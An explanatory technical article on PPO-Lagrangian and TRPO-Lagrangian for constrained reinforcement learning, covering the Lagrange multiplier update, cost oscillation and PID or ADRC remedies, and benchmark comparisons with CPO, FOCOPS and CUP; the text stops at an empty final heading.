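# PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian: constrained reinforcement learning with a learned penalty

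## What problem do PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian solve, and how?

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. Each adds a penalty for harm to a widely used training algorithm, either Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). During training, the weight of the penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays under it. Researchers at OpenAI built both algorithms in 2019 as baselines for a benchmark, and researchers have since used the same scheme to train language models.

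In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions according to its policy, which is now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network to raise the policy's return, the expected total reward over an episode.

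### A limit instead of a price

In one kind of task from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), a simulated robot drives around a flat arena towards a goal, which moves elsewhere each time the robot reaches it. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the goal and for reaching it. The floor also has circular hazards that the robot can drive through, but each step inside one adds 1 to a cost, which is tracked separately from the reward. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the average cost per episode is limited to 25, so the robot may spend at most 2.5% of its time in hazards on average.

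The mathematical name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a distribution over starting states. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, and with J_R(π) for the return of policy π, J_C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the limit, the problem reads:

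maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a robot that avoids hazards in three episodes and spends 100 steps in them in the fourth satisfies the constraint with an average cost of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions of the problem, which limit the probability of a bad episode, the average cost over the worst episodes, or the expected cost in every state, but their experiments and the two algorithms use the plain average.

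It is hard to choose a fixed penalty that keeps an agent within a safety limit. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent can fail to learn anything. Suppose the agent loses w points of reward for each step in a hazard and is otherwise trained in the ordinary way. The designer knows the limit on hazard steps, but w sets a trade-off between hazard steps and progress. The number of hazard steps that a given w produces depends on how densely the hazards lie, how well the robot steers, and how progress is scaled. Doubling all the rewards halves the deterrent effect of the same w, but doesn't change the meaning of a limit of 25 steps. Ray and colleagues describe the problem as the lack of any invertible map, checkable before training, from the safety requirement to the correct trade-off.

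A second objection to fixed penalties is that they may produce a safe final policy without accounting for safety during training. The objection is fair, but the Lagrangian methods only partly answer it. They react to violations after the agent has committed them, and the paper that raises the objection acknowledges that standard methods of this type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

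Limits also have an advantage unrelated to tuning. Safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for every hazard step it avoids, down to zero, whereas a limit lets the agent focus on the task once its average cost is low enough.

### The Lagrangian

The standard way to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one is to attach a price to the constraint and let the price vary. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that may not go below zero, and the function to optimise is the Lagrangian:

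L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

We choose the policy to maximize L and λ to minimize it. This recovers the original problem, which we can see by fixing a policy and finding the λ that minimizes L. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative, so L is smallest when λ is zero, where it equals the return. A policy that breaks the limit therefore scores minus infinity, and one that keeps it scores its own return, so the highest-scoring policy is the best one within the limit.

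No algorithm can afford to search for the worst λ afresh for every policy, so in practice training takes a step on the policy, then a step on λ, and repeats. Optimisers call this a primal-dual method. The step on λ follows from the derivative of L with respect to λ, which is −(J_C − d). Moving against the derivative with step size η, and refusing to go below zero, gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

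The rule needs only the measured cost. λ rises when the robot averages 40 hazard steps and falls when it averages 10. If training settles, either the cost equals the limit, or λ is zero and the robot stays within the limit without any penalty.

In the policy update, λd is a constant and drops out, which leaves J_R − λJ_C. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, which is why the method is so easy to add to existing algorithms. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial for an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives the whole objective in this shorter form. But the update to λ needs d, because without it λ would keep increasing as long as the cost was positive.

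The designer must now choose two numbers instead of w: the starting value of λ and the step size η. The OmniSafe tutorial warns that if either is too large the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small it may break the constraint. But while a wrong w makes training aim at the wrong policy, however long it runs, a wrong η only affects how training approaches the right one, which may be too slowly or too abruptly.

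These ideas predate the 2019 paper. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard account of CMDP theory, and linear programming can find the optimal policy directly when a problem is finite and its dynamics are known. In 2005, Vivek Borkar described an actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs in which the actor adjusts the policy, the critic estimates how good it is, and the multiplier changes more slowly than either. Yinlam Chow and co-authors followed in 2015 with a primal-dual method for limiting risk. As Achiam, Held and colleagues summarise it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), that method takes policy steps on a mixture of return and risk while learning the proportions of the mixture. In 2018, Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor applied the idea to deep networks with Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and trains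 a single critic on the difference. OpenAI's researchers then combined the approach with PPO and TRPO and provided a set of tasks for comparing the results.

### What PPO and TRPO contribute

Both algorithms improve a policy using data that an earlier version collected. These data are reliable only while the new policy stays close to the old one, and a single bad update can ruin a neural network policy. The two algorithms differ in how they keep each update small.

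Each of them starts from the advantage A of an action, meaning how much better the action turns out than the policy's average action in the same state. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO looks at the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

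where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a good action earns no further credit once its probability has gone up by 20%, and a bad one yields no further gain once its probability has gone down by 20%. The incentive to move further disappears.

TRPO explicitly bounds how much the policy may change in one update. It maximises the average advantage under the new policy, subject to an upper bound on the KL divergence between the new and old policies, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This bound is unrelated to the cost limit d and would apply even if the task had no hazards.

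### One training iteration

Each iteration begins with the current policy acting in the environment. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps per iteration for their simpler robots, or thirty episodes. The average cost per episode is the estimate of J_C.

Next comes the multiplier. In the code for PPO-Lagrangian, OmniSafe updates λ from the average episode cost first and the policy second, so that the new price already applies to the data just collected. (The library's tutorial describes the reverse order, which would delay the price by one iteration.)

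The algorithm then estimates two advantages for each action in the batch, A_R for reward and A_C for cost. A positive A_C means that the action led to more cost than the policy's average. The baselines for these estimates come from two separate critics, networks that predict future reward and future cost from a given state. A single critic trained on r − λc, as in RCPO, would also work, but its target would change whenever λ changed, while the targets of separate critics do not depend on λ.

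The multiplier and the policy update can weight the same costs differently. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, train PPO-Lagrangian on simulated driving with typical settings. The multiplier responds to the plain sum of costs over an episode, while the advantages discount the future by a factor of 0.99 per step. A collision 100 steps ahead therefore carries about 37% of its full weight in the policy update, and one 500 steps ahead carries less than 1%, though both count fully toward the multiplier.

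With both advantages in hand, the algorithm merges them:

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

The numerator is the Lagrangian applied to each action. Dividing by 1 + λ makes it a weighted average, with weight 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on avoiding cost. A large λ therefore changes the direction of the policy update but leaves its size about the same. Without the division, a λ of 50 would make the training signal, and so the policy update, roughly fifty times as large as usual.

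The rest of each algorithm is plain PPO or plain TRPO, applied to the merged advantage. In the TRPO version, OmniSafe computes a direction of improvement, scales it to the KL ceiling, and tries the full step. If the objective gets worse or the divergence exceeds the ceiling, it shrinks the step by a fifth and tries again, up to fifteen tries in total. If none passes, it keeps the old policy. Because the KL ceiling sets the length of the step, multiplying all the advantages by a constant doesn't change the step. The division by 1 + λ therefore matters only in PPO-Lagrangian.

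Implementations of PPO-Lagrangian differ in what they clip. OmniSafe uses the merged advantage in PPO's unmodified objective, so clipping applies to reward and cost together. FSRL, another open-source library, clips only the reward term, leaves the cost term as ρA_C with no bounds, and rescales the sum afterwards. The difference matters for an action that is good for reward but bad for cost, and whose probability has already risen by more than 20%. In OmniSafe, such an action contributes no gradient if its merged advantage is still positive. In FSRL, only the reward term's gradient becomes zero, and the cost term keeps lowering the action's probability. Because nothing in FSRL's objective limits the cost term, the library relies on a separate check that ends the update when the policy has moved too far.

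By default, the same code also divides each advantage by its standard deviation across the batch before weighting the cost. λ then no longer converts raw cost into raw reward, so a λ of 2 can represent different tradeoffs in different runs. This scaling doesn't affect the update rule, which keeps changing λ as long as the measured cost differs from d.

### A worked example

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a third library, gives concrete values: a limit of 25, an observed cost of 50, a starting λ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. By the update rule above,

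λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876

The library's code would give a different number because, like many implementations, it computes the step with Adam, an optimiser normally used for neural networks. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step both averages contain a single gradient, so the division cancels its size and leaves only its sign. The step is therefore 0.035 whatever the size of the violation, and λ becomes about 0.036. OmniSafe has the same discrepancy within one file, where the comments give the plain rule but the code calls whichever optimiser the user has selected.

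Tetteh and Fleming's training logs include two runs with the same limit, starting value of λ and step size. In the first round of training, one run exceeded the limit by 45.45 and the other by 150.40, but λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both.

The table shows how this affects the policy, using an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5. It gives the action's merged advantage after one update of λ, for SafePO's example and for the two logged violations.

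| Cost above the limit | λ, plain rule | Merged advantage | λ, Adam | Merged advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.876 | 0.30 | 0.036 | 0.95 |
| 45.45 | 1.592 | 0.08 | 0.036 | 0.95 |
| 150.40 | 5.265 | −0.26 | 0.036 | 0.95 |

Under the plain rule, the response grows with the violation, and the largest violation makes training discourage an otherwise attractive action. With Adam, that action remains almost as attractive as it would be with no constraint.

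Later changes to λ depend on Adam's accumulated averages, but they stay small. In the runs that Tetteh and Fleming examined at this step size, λ always changed by less than 0.046 per round. Adam does make λ change smoothly, which is SafePO's stated reason for using it, but it also makes λ change slowly. The action in the table stops being attractive only when λ passes 2. If the cost stayed at 50, λ would pass 2 at the third update under the plain rule and at the fifty-eighth under Adam. Tetteh and Fleming's standard runs of a million steps contain only fifty updates.

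## Why do costs oscillate during training, and what reduces it?

The update rule for λ always pushes the cost back towards the limit, but in practice the cost tends to overshoot the limit and then swing above and below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw this in most of the tasks they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks released by Ray and colleagues. Most convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods concern the end of training or the average over it, so they don't rule out large swings along the way.

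### What the convergence results cover

For any fixed λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the return of the best policy within the limit, because the penalty does not lower that policy's value. Even with the λ that makes this maximum as low as possible, it may still exceed the best return within the limit, and the difference is called the duality gap. If the gap is positive, training with the best λ would still target a value that no policy within the limit can reach. Reinforcement learning is non-convex, and non-convex problems often have such a gap.

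Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that CMDPs are an exception, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is then the sum of each frequency times its reward, and the cost is the sum of each frequency times its cost. For any two policies, a third has frequencies exactly halfway between theirs. If one policy earns 10 at a cost of 10 and another earns 20 at a cost of 40, some policy earns 15 at a cost of 25. The best return, plotted against the limit, therefore forms a curve that never bends upwards, and its slope at the chosen limit is the right λ.

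This holds for the set of all policies, but a neural network can only approximate some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of ε in every state, its frequencies are off by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 100ε. A flexible enough network can make this as small as desired, though training may not find the right weights. The result also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, in which the designer knows only a range for these probabilities and plans for the worst case.

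A zero duality gap means that a suitable λ exists, but it doesn't guarantee that alternating updates will find it. Borkar's 2005 proof and Tessler's 2018 proof both require λ to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has nearly adapted to each λ before λ changes again. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) notes that Borkar's guarantee applies only in the limit of endless training, and Tessler's only to locally optimal policies. In 2020, Dongsheng Ding and co-authors proved a convergence rate for a related method based on natural policy gradients. Its average shortfall in return and average constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, so halving them takes four times as many updates.

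A training run whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 meets a limit of 25 on average, but half of its policies exceed the limit. It is not always safe to stop training and keep the last policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that moves between a hub and two sites. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the hub. From the hub it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return. Choosing between the two options with equal probability at every step solves the problem. But if each site has its own multiplier, which acts as a bonus for being there, the best policy for those bonuses visits only the site with the larger one. The other site's multiplier then rises until it is larger, and the agent switches. The long-run averages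 meet both requirements, but each policy neglects one of the sites. When both bonuses equal the reward at the hub, all policies score the same, so maximizing the score does not identify the correct one.

As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the policy λ as an input and continuing to update λ after training. In 2023, Dongsheng Ding and colleagues proved that the last policy itself converges, but for two modified algorithms. One adds regularising terms to the Lagrangian, and the other uses an extrapolated gradient at each update. Standard PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian include neither modification.

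None of these results guarantees that the policies used during training stay within the limit. The requirement that λ change slowly makes this harder, since training may pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty is large enough to matter. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the oscillations rule out the plain Lagrangian method when the limit sets a safety margin against a catastrophe that must never happen.

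### Where the oscillation comes from

The explanation is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied how to minimise a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0 by moving x downhill on the Lagrangian while λ moves uphill. In continuous time, with a dash for the rate of change, the two rules are

x′ = −∇f(x) − λ∇g(x)

λ′ = αg(x)

where α sets the speed of the multiplier. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

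x″ + Ax′ + αg(x)∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The last term acts as the spring, pulling x towards the constraint, and A acts as the friction. If A is positive definite (there is friction in every direction) and x and λ stay bounded, the system settles on the constraint. But A consists entirely of second derivatives, so it is zero when f and g are linear.

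The simplest such case is to maximise x subject to x = d, where x stands for both return and cost. Then x′ = 1 − λ and λ′ = α(x − d), which combine into

x″ + α(x − d) = 0

Nothing damps the oscillation, so x never settles. The period is 2π/√α, or about 63 time units at α = 0.01. If x starts at the limit with λ = 0, it swings 10 units to either side of the limit, while λ swings between 0 and 2, around its correct value of 1. λ rises as long as x is above the limit, so it peaks just as x returns to the limit, and the excess penalty then pushes x well below it.

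A faster multiplier makes the cost swings shorter and smaller. At α = 1, each swing lasts about 6 time units and reaches only 1 unit from the limit. The convergence proofs require a slow multiplier, but a slow multiplier prevents oscillation only if there is enough friction for the policy to settle at each λ. Without friction, a slow multiplier produces the widest swings.

The other cure is to add friction. Suppose λ also responds to the rate at which x changes, so that λ′ = α(x − d) + βx′. The equation becomes

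x″ + βx′ + α(x − d) = 0

With α = 0.01, the oscillation disappears once β reaches 0.2. From the same starting point, x now rises 3.7 units above the limit and returns to it without falling below. Because λ is the integral of λ′, the new term adds β(x − d) to λ, a penalty proportional to the current violation.

Platt and Barr ran into oscillation when decoding a noisy signal into a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column. Their objective was linear, and the plain method oscillated indefinitely. They damped the oscillations by adding a penalty on the squared violation. A penalty strength of 0.2 was enough for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 matrices, and any strength from 0.02 to 2 had a damping effect.

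CMDPs are prone to the same oscillation because return and cost are both linear in the frequencies of states and actions, so their second derivatives with respect to those frequencies are zero. This linearity helps close the duality gap, but it also removes damping. The example isn't an exact match, because training adjusts a network's weights, and return and cost are curved functions of those weights. That curvature can add damping in some directions and remove it in others, so we can use the example to explain why costs tend to oscillate, but not to predict the period in a real run.

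### PID control of the multiplier

Under the plain rule, λ is the step size times the sum of all past violations, apart from its starting value and the floor at zero. Engineers call this integral control, and the quarter-cycle lag between cost and λ is a familiar symptom of a badly tuned integral controller. Stooke and colleagues found that lag in their training curves and turned to the usual remedy, PID control, which also uses the present error and its rate of change. Their algorithm has three strengths to choose, K_P, K_I and K_D. It starts with the running sum I and the previous cost J_prev at zero and repeats five steps at every iteration:

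1. Δ ← J_C − d
2. ∂ ← max(0, J_C − J_prev)
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)
5. J_prev ← J_C

The first line computes the violation, and the second computes any increase in cost since the last iteration. The third adds the violation to the running sum. This sum can't fall below zero, so a long safe stretch can't offset later violations. The fourth line combines the three signals into λ, and the fifth stores the cost for the next iteration. With K_P and K_D set to zero, this is the plain update with step size K_I.

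The integral term has to stay, because at a steady cost exactly equal to the limit the other two terms are zero, and the agent would face no penalty at all. The proportional term supplies the friction. This example uses a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0:

| Measured cost | λ with K_P = 0 | λ with K_P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 35 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0 |

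The plain λ is still rising while the cost falls from 45 to 35. With the proportional term, λ starts high and drops as the violation shrinks.

The derivative term can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit. It responds only to increases, so it does not slow a decrease in cost. Because cost estimates are noisy, and differences between them are noisier, the implementation feeds moving averages into the proportional and derivative terms and measures the increase over 15 iterations instead of one.

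Stooke and colleagues also correct for the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the correct λ ten times as large, so all three strengths would need retuning. To avoid this, they multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|, before combining the gradients with the usual weights. At λ = 1, reward and cost then influence the policy equally, whatever their units. They tested this on PointGoal1, an easy task with a simple robot, by scaling the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training varied greatly across the three scales, but the correction made it almost identical.

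Their main tests added PID control to PPO. In DoggoGoal2, a four-legged robot with twelve joints has to reach a series of goals, with a cost limit of 50. They tried K_I at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, each with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting. Without the proportional term (K_P = 0), a larger K_I made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they vanished, as in the spring example, but the return also fell. With the proportional term, most of the oscillation disappeared at every K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high at every K_I below 0.1.

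Runs on DoggoButton1, where the same robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200, show why a fast plain update lowers the return. At K_I = 0.1, noise in the measured cost made the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), swing between its extremes, so the policy trained almost entirely on reward in some iterations and almost entirely on cost in others. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady, and the robot could learn from reward at every iteration. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

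PID's benefit is therefore good control of cost without the loss of return, rather than simply fewer violations. When Stooke and colleagues added up the violations over whole runs on four tasks, the proportional term clearly reduced them at K_I below 0.1. Above that, the plain update was already fast enough that the term made little difference. This evidence comes from four runs per setting with hand-tuned strengths, and a later study from Leiden found that PID is not consistently better than the plain update. The step sizes also don't carry over to libraries that update λ with Adam.

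### Estimating the disturbance

PID strengths that suit one task may not suit another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC), another engineering technique. ADRC treats everything that changes the cost apart from λ, including noise and the policy's own learning, as a single disturbance. A running calculation called an observer estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the rule for λ compensates for it. The method sets the observer's speed according to how abruptly the cost has been changing. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and declines smoothly to the limit, which avoids a large, sudden correction early in training.

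They ran all three versions themselves in OmniSafe, with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of training spent violating the cost limit, and the spread of that percentage, on two simulated driving tasks.

| Update of λ | PPO, CarPush | PPO, RacecarGoal | TRPO, CarPush | TRPO, RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68 ± 19 | 81 ± 19 | 55 ± 7 | 64 ± 23 |
| PID | 62 ± 11 | 72 ± 25 | 45 ± 3 | 49 ± 15 |
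| ADRC | 42 ± 15 | 47 ± 22 | 29 ± 4 | 34 ± 8 |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every column, but for PPO the spreads overlap heavily, and five seeds are too few to determine the size of the gain. The result is much clearer for TRPO on CarPush, though the agent was still over the limit for 29% of training.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from estimating disturbances. Written out in full, the ADRC rule amounts to PID control with a moving target, strengths that depend on one another, and a correction for the target's acceleration. In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 79% with PID and 33% with the complete method. Removing the moving target raised the complete method's rate to 65%, and removing the observer's speed setting raised it to 54%, so the target seems to matter at least as much as the observer. These figures come without spreads, and the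 complete method had a 47% violation rate on the same task in the main comparison.

### Quadratic penalties and smaller policy steps

Platt and Barr's squared penalty has also returned, under the name of the augmented Lagrangian. The policy now maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (c/2) max(0, J_C − d)²

Above the limit, the slope of the extra term acts like immediately adding c(J_C − d) to the multiplier. Achiam shows that combining a quadratic penalty with the plain update is equivalent to PID control without the derivative term, with c as K_P. Unlike that penalty, the one here switches off below the limit.

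*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds this penalty into PPO, with clipping for both reward and cost. It can also add a multiple of the latest change in cost to each update of λ. Successive changes add up to the total change in cost, so this works as a second proportional term, though the paper describes it as momentum. In tests on four simulated robot tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the safety limits on all four, by the paper's count. The version of PPO-EAL with the extra term earned less than 2% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on three tasks. On the fourth, reaching with a robot arm, it earned 33.7 against 18.7. A stronger penalty isn't always safer. On a walking robot, raising c to more than 20 times its default led to violations, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the penalty outweighing the rest of the policy update.

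Oscillation gets worse when every state has its own limit and a neural network supplies a separate λ for each. Raising λ near a hazard can then also raise it in nearby safe states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use the quadratic penalty and train the network to match a target λ computed for each state, instead of adjusting its weights directly from the constraint violation.

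Chen and colleagues change the policy's step size and keep the rule for λ. The slope of the Lagrangian grows with λ, so a step that was safe before can become too long. In a test of PPO-Lagrangian with λ held fixed, a policy step size of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1 but worse at λ = 5. They therefore divide the step size by λ plus a constant, or by the square of such a sum. The usual division by 1 + λ has a similar effect in plain gradient ascent.

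They tested both formulas on four simple tasks with a cost limit of 10 and five runs per setting, using PID control for λ throughout. The formulas beat every constant step size on two tasks and roughly matched the best constant on the others. The formulas were also less sensitive to tuning. Across eight settings on one task, the return averaged 514 with a constant step size and about 530 with either formula, and it varied less than half as much with the formulas. The average cost was 9.0 with the constant step size, 9.9 with the squared formula and 11.0 with the simpler one, which is above the limit.

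## How well do they perform against other constrained methods?

In their first large comparison, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian kept much closer to the cost limit than their main rival, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), but earned a third or less of an unconstrained agent's reward. Papers on several newer algorithms report higher returns at the same limits. The Lagrangian baselines score very differently from one paper to the next, so it is hard to tell how much of that lead is real.

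### Safety Gym

The first comparison used Safety Gym, which has three robots and three tasks. Point turns and moves forwards or backwards, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The tasks are reaching goals, pressing buttons, and pushing a box to a goal. Each pairing of robot and task has two constrained versions, the second more crowded, which makes 18 environments. Besides hazards, they contain fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

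Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 in all 18 environments and ran each algorithm with three random seeds. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. They measured each agent's average return and average cost per episode at the end of training. They also measured the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps, to include harm done while learning. They acknowledge that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

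The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO. "Violation" counts only the cost above the limit, so 0 means the agent stayed within the limit and 1 means it exceeded it by as much as PPO did.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Doggo only | Violation, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
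| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% of PPO's excess cost, while CPO removed only about 40%. CPO earned far more reward, but it ranks below the Lagrangian methods because Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it.

On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian kept violations low only because it learned almost nothing, though plain PPO learned to walk and reach goals with the same robot. On Point, which is easy to move, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.348. Across all robots, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.509 of PPO's return in the sparser environments but only 0.153 in the denser ones.

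A return of 0.331 isn't necessarily a poor result, because PPO earned some of its reward by driving through hazards. The benchmark doesn't measure the best return possible within the limit. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the scores don't show the best any class can do.

### Why CPO did better in 2017

These results contradicted the paper that introduced CPO. At each update, CPO chooses the small policy change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. To make this tractable, it treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights. It computes the multiplier from scratch at each update. If no small change can bring the cost within the limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost.

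In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on five tasks in which robots ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. The baseline used the same trust-region policy updates as CPO but with a learned multiplier, so it closely resembled TRPO-Lagrangian. On the simpler tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while the baseline often overshot or undershot it. In one task, the baseline kept a four-legged robot roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero kept the simplest robot safe but could substantially reduce the return.

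In Safety Gym, CPO failed to meet the constraint limit in virtually every environment. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym*, called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the CPO and Safety Gym papers, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain its poor results. Ray and colleagues attribute them to CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder than the earlier ones.

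Such errors would probably hurt CPO more because it relies on a linear model to predict how each update will change the cost. If the model overestimates the reduction, the policy stays over the limit, and the next update can repeat the mistake. The Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier using the measured cost, so the penalty keeps rising until that cost falls to the limit.

Ray and colleagues also ran CPO without a component used in the 2017 paper. In four of the five 2017 tasks, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, which created a safety margin. They judged both methods on this enlarged cost. Leaving out the estimate probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, because CPO still came close to the limit in a 2017 test without it, but that test used the older tasks.

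### FOCOPS, CUP and P3O

Some of the algorithms that outscore PPO-Lagrangian still learn a multiplier in the same way. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, introduced one of them, FOCOPS. It changes the policy update. FOCOPS first works out an ideal next policy, without asking whether the network can represent it:

π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((A_R − λA_C)/τ)

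Here π is the current policy and τ is a fixed number. A smaller τ makes the new policy put more probability on the actions that look best. Training then moves the network towards this new policy, skipping any state where the policy has already changed too much. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer algorithm, describes FOCOPS as a primal-dual method.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross compared FOCOPS with their own runs of PPO-Lagrangian on six walking or swimming robots with speed limits and two circle tasks, using ten seeds. FOCOPS got higher reward on all eight tasks, with costs at or close to the limit. The gap ranged from 31.9 versus 29.7 on Swimmer, where the confidence intervals overlap, to 4,530 versus 471 on Humanoid. TRPO-Lagrangian came closer to FOCOPS on Humanoid, with 4,062.

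CUP, which Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) presented in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, splits each update into two steps. The first improves the reward without considering the cost. The second starts from that result and uses a learned multiplier, as PPO-Lagrangian does, to search for the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. In ten-seed tests, CUP's average cost was within the limit on all five tasks, and its reward was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on four. On the fifth, Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was slightly higher, 35.6 against 33.4, but its cost was 54.9 against a limit of 24.5.

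*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents P3O, which replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty factor in PPO's clipped objective. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, this one applies only to cost above the limit, so an agent within the limit is not penalized. If the factor is larger than the correct λ, the penalty for exceeding the limit always outweighs the extra reward. The designer therefore needs only a factor that is large enough, which is easier than finding the exact trade-off. The paper proves that a finite factor suffices, and it reports more reward and better constraint satisfaction than leading algorithms of the time on simulated locomotion tasks.

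The FOCOPS and CUP papers share several tasks, with almost identical limits, so we can compare their baselines directly.

| Task | Algorithm | Measure | FOCOPS paper | CUP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | TRPO-Lagrangian | Return | 4,062 | 308 |
| Humanoid | FOCOPS | Return | 4,530 | 543 |
| Humanoid-Circle | PPO-Lagrangian | Return | 1,025 | 243 |
| Humanoid-Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | Return | 698 | 384 |
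| Swimmer | PPO-Lagrangian | Cost (limit 24.5) | 24.7 | 54.9 |

On Humanoid-Circle, even the order of the two Lagrangian methods reverses between papers. CUP won on Humanoid in its own paper with a return of 1,067, about a quarter of TRPO-Lagrangian's return in the FOCOPS paper. Different training lengths or settings could explain such gaps. In the published comparisons, FOCOPS and CUP beat particular runs of PPO-Lagrangian that may have been far from its best.

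### Shared benchmarks and code

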